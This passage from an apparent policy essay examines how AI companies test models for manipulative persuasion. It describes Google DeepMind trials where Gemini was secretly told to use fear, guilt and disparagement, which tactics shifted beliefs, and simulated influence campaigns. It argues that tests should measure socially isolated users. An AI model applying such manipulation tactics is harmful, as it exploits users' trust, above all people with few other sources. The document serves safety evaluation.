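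The benchmark has limits as a safety test. It compares average shifts across many proposals, so an AI that was fair on 64 of them and deceptive on one could still score well. Averages can also hide opposite movements. Owen might move 20 points towards abolition while somebody else moves 20 points away. Hewitt and colleagues add that experts must choose the briefing material, that the polls go out of date, and that their results apply only to the United States. They also advise against training models to match the polls, because an AI can produce the same shift by worse means, or may know something the poll's participants didn't.

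They recommend examining large disagreements with the polls one at a time, particularly any that would benefit the company that made the model. On a tax question, for instance, a researcher could read the conversations to see whether the AI supplied a fact missing from the briefing material or left out an argument that the poll's participants found persuasive.

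## Whether safety tests should cover isolated users

Before releasing a new model, some AI companies test whether it could manipulate people. Companies that use human participants could ask participants how many people they talk to, or give some of them a second source of information. This is worth doing only if the results could change what a company does.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation trials

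Akbulut and colleagues' trials of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro are the existing safety tests closest to the designs proposed above. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements in each country.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages each way with the AI, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For about half of these people, the AI was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while for the others it was instructed not to deceive anyone. Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement.

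Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective on investment, followed by policy and then health. On health, the AI without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. The health cards may have been unusually persuasive because the team presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the AI more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

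Results also differed by country, with statistically significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. On policy and health, people in India were more likely to act on their view but less likely to strengthen it. However, these comparisons pooled the groups within each country and did not measure the AI's effect against that country's control group. If people in India were more willing to donate regardless of what they had read, the pooled figures would differ even if the AI was equally persuasive in every country.

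On policy, the AI used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its messages when its instructions called for it and in 8.8% when they didn't, yet the two versions were about equally successful. Manipulative instructions made a clear difference in only a few cases, such as strengthening people's views about investments. A company therefore has to judge the danger by measuring the effects on people, not by counting manipulative messages.

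Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their environment. The last two tactics could also turn a user against other sources of information. But the AI chose when to use each tactic, so it may have disparaged others mainly when it was already persuading the participant.

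Akbulut and colleagues describe survey questions about participants' trust in AI and skill with it, but none about loneliness, contacts or other sources of information. The design also kept other sources out. In the policy part, participants couldn't leave the browser window, because the team had invented the campaign groups and didn't want anyone to look them up. The team also invented the funds and supplements, so nobody could have heard about them from a friend. The AI did best with the funds and worst with the supplements, so a lack of outside information about a product doesn't reliably make an AI persuasive.

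### What companies test before release

Google DeepMind published some of these results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The current version of the policy behind that report, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company argues against costly extra security for such models, partly because it expects "social defenses" to limit large-scale misuse. Those defences presumably include friends, journalists and others who can dispute what an AI says, and isolated users have fewer of them.

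Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two safety tests that used simulated people. In each, the model ran a fake campaign on simulated social media, one to depress turnout for a candidate and the other to inflame social divisions. A version with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, respectively.

These scores were in the range for Anthropic's upper tier of manipulation risk. A model in that tier can build relationships, exploit trust and change someone's beliefs over the long term without the person noticing. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the scores were close to the test's ceiling and Claude also played the targets. It acknowledged that only tests with human participants can show whether a person comes to trust the model or keeps a new belief. It is developing a more realistic test. Anthropic's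 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports slightly lower capability on the influence-campaign test.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its main policy on severe risks in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. He found this unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

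OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers harmful manipulation. But OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may address such risks better than testing it beforehand. Monitoring is better suited to detecting influence operations, where many accounts may push the same message, than to finding isolated users, because a chat log doesn't show whom else a person talks to unless they mention it.

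None of these three approaches would reveal whether isolated users are at greater risk. Google DeepMind describes no measure of isolation, Anthropic's test has no human participants, and OpenAI does not require models to pass a manipulation test before release.

### What European rules cover

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, including AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is likely to.

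The vulnerabilities must also come from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission excluded loneliness from this list because anyone may experience it, but said that exploiting loneliness could still break Article 5's separate ban on manipulative techniques. An 85-year-old who lives alone might have protection because of her age, while Owen, if he is 40 and healthy, would probably have to rely on the manipulation ban.

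The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code mainly covers AI that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model that misled a million isolated users one at a time might fit that description, but one that badly harmed a few hundred probably would not. Neither the Act nor the code calls for companies to compare isolated users with others.

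### Why an average may not be enough

A company that knows only the average effect may protect the wrong people, or protect everyone at unnecessary cost. Suppose a chatbot gives slanted advice about a medicine, and 2% of its users stop taking it. The rate is 1% among the nine in ten users who check with somebody else and 11% among the one in ten who check with nobody. More than half of those who stop are therefore people who checked with nobody, and a company that knew this could prevent most of the harm by getting a pharmacist's advice to that group.

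Google DeepMind's results are another reason to look beyond the average, because an AI that did well on investment did badly on health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that companies should test models in the settings where people will use them. They name companionship, mental health and romance as settings they didn't cover, and these are where a user is most likely to have the AI as a main confidant. But differences between topics don't show that users' social lives matter, so this is a reason to measure isolation but not a basis for predicting the result.

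Months with a single adviser could also affect Owen differently from one conversation, particularly if his trust in the AI grows. Anthropic's upper tier includes trust and long-term changes in belief. Isolation could affect both, so a test of that tier that ignored it would be incomplete.

### Objections and replies

Critics could object that existing trials already come close to a worst case, because participants hear only the AI's side. In Google DeepMind's policy trials, they also couldn't open a search engine. A company that relies on an acceptable average effect in these trials would be erring on the side of caution, because the effect on someone with other sources should usually be smaller.

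This is a good argument about single conversations, but it is much weaker if isolation takes effect slowly, because participants still have everything they learned from friends before the trial.

A different objection is that persuasiveness isn't what limits an AI's influence. Simon calls it the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues supports this, since the chatbot rarely had a chance to mention its topic. Simon is probably right about political campaigns that want to reach strangers.

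Even if someone talks to a chatbot for an hour a day, it can influence their view of inheritance tax only if the subject comes up. A company could check how often such subjects come up by asking participants which decisions about money, health or politics they have discussed with an AI in the past month. If isolated people rarely discuss these topics with a chatbot, the risk to them is small even if they are easy to persuade.

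The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, gives a related reason not to worry. He argues that AI persuasion is unlikely to happen "in a vacuum", because people who hear one side will probably hear the other, especially during an election. He also expects people to stop trusting models that spread lies.

Both of these protections depend on other sources, since somebody has to make the opposing case or expose the lie. They should work for Nadia but may not work for Owen. Owen might keep another protection that Stafford mentions, which is that whatever first led a person to a belief tends to reassert itself later. If Owen opposed abolition because of his own experience, he might return to that view without anyone's help.

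Sceptics can also point out that the evidence is thin. No published trial has varied isolation during AI persuasion, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial the strength of people's social networks didn't change the main effects of a flattering chatbot. A company with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on better-established dangers. But this is a much stronger objection to an expensive study than to a few extra survey questions, which would help supply the missing evidence.

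The last worries are about the size of the tests and the stigma they could create. Comparing subgroups takes far more participants than measuring an average, as the sample sizes above show. A headline calling lonely people gullible could embarrass them and help fraudsters choose targets. Companies might also respond by limiting what lonely users can discuss, which would take an honest source of information away from people who have few others.

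Researchers can avoid some of this by varying people's sources instead of sorting people into types. A finding that people changed their views more when they heard only the AI would describe a situation anyone could be in, and it would suggest a remedy. Companies could also apply any resulting safeguard to everyone, for instance by showing the best opposing argument whenever a user asks about a major financial decision, so they wouldn't have to guess from people's messages who is lonely. The cost of testing is harder to avoid, but it differs greatly between the possible tests.

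### Three ways to test

The cheapest option is to add the six Lubben questions, the three loneliness questions and a few about users' other sources of information to trials that companies already run. If isolation had been as common among Google DeepMind's 10,101 participants as in Menec and colleagues' Canadian sample, about 1,900 of them would have been isolated. In that case, by the earlier method, all nine studies combined would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the AI that was 0.15 standard deviations larger among isolated people. A single study would have had the same chance only if the difference were about three times as large.

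Google DeepMind could therefore have learned something useful by taking a few minutes of each participant's time. It wouldn't have learned whether isolation caused the difference, but a company can sometimes decide whom to protect without knowing the cause.

The second option is to add an opposing source. Google DeepMind could have had some participants hear from an opposing AI after their conversation with Gemini. To measure Gemini's effect, it would also have needed a group who read the cards and then heard from the opposing AI.

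The third option is to follow heavy users for several months. Every few weeks, with their consent, researchers could give some of them a short persuasive conversation with the AI on a harmless topic, and others a neutral chat for comparison. The researchers could then see whether the AI's effect grew, and whether it grew more among people with few other sources of information. Adding the weekly phone calls described earlier would show whether having company makes a difference.

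| Test | Result | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation questions in existing trials | Isolated people move much further | Judge the model by its effect on them as well as by the average, and recruit more of them next time |
| Isolation questions in existing trials | The trial rules out a large difference | Keep using the average for single conversations |
| Counter-voice groups | The AI contributes much less when an opponent speaks | Build opposing arguments into the product, and assume a larger effect on users who have no other source |
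| Counter-voice groups | The AI contributes about as much either way | Reduce the AI's own persuasiveness instead of relying on opponents to weaken it |
| Long study of heavy users | The AI's effect grows over the months | Stop clearing companion products on the basis of single conversations, and add safeguards for heavy use |
| Long study of heavy users | The AI's effect stays the same | Rely on short tests, and repeat them for new models |

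In the fourth row, opposing arguments could still be worth offering, because they can reduce the net change in users' beliefs even if the AI contributes as much as before.

A company should decide before the trial how large a difference would change its plans. Otherwise, it could call almost any result reassuring.

Long studies are too slow for deciding whether to release a particular model. Anthropic published system cards on 1 and 22 September 2026, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing another in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A developer would replace several models before a six-month study ended. Such a study could still inform rules for a whole type of product, such as companion apps, or show at what level of use a company should start checking on people.

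Companies that already test models on people should add the questions now. They could add the counter-voice groups in their next large trial, starting with investment, where Google DeepMind found the largest effects and a mistake can cost users their savings. Anthropic is still designing its new test, so it could include both from the start. At least one company or public institute should run a long study even if the short tests find nothing, because effects that take months to develop won't show up in a single conversation.
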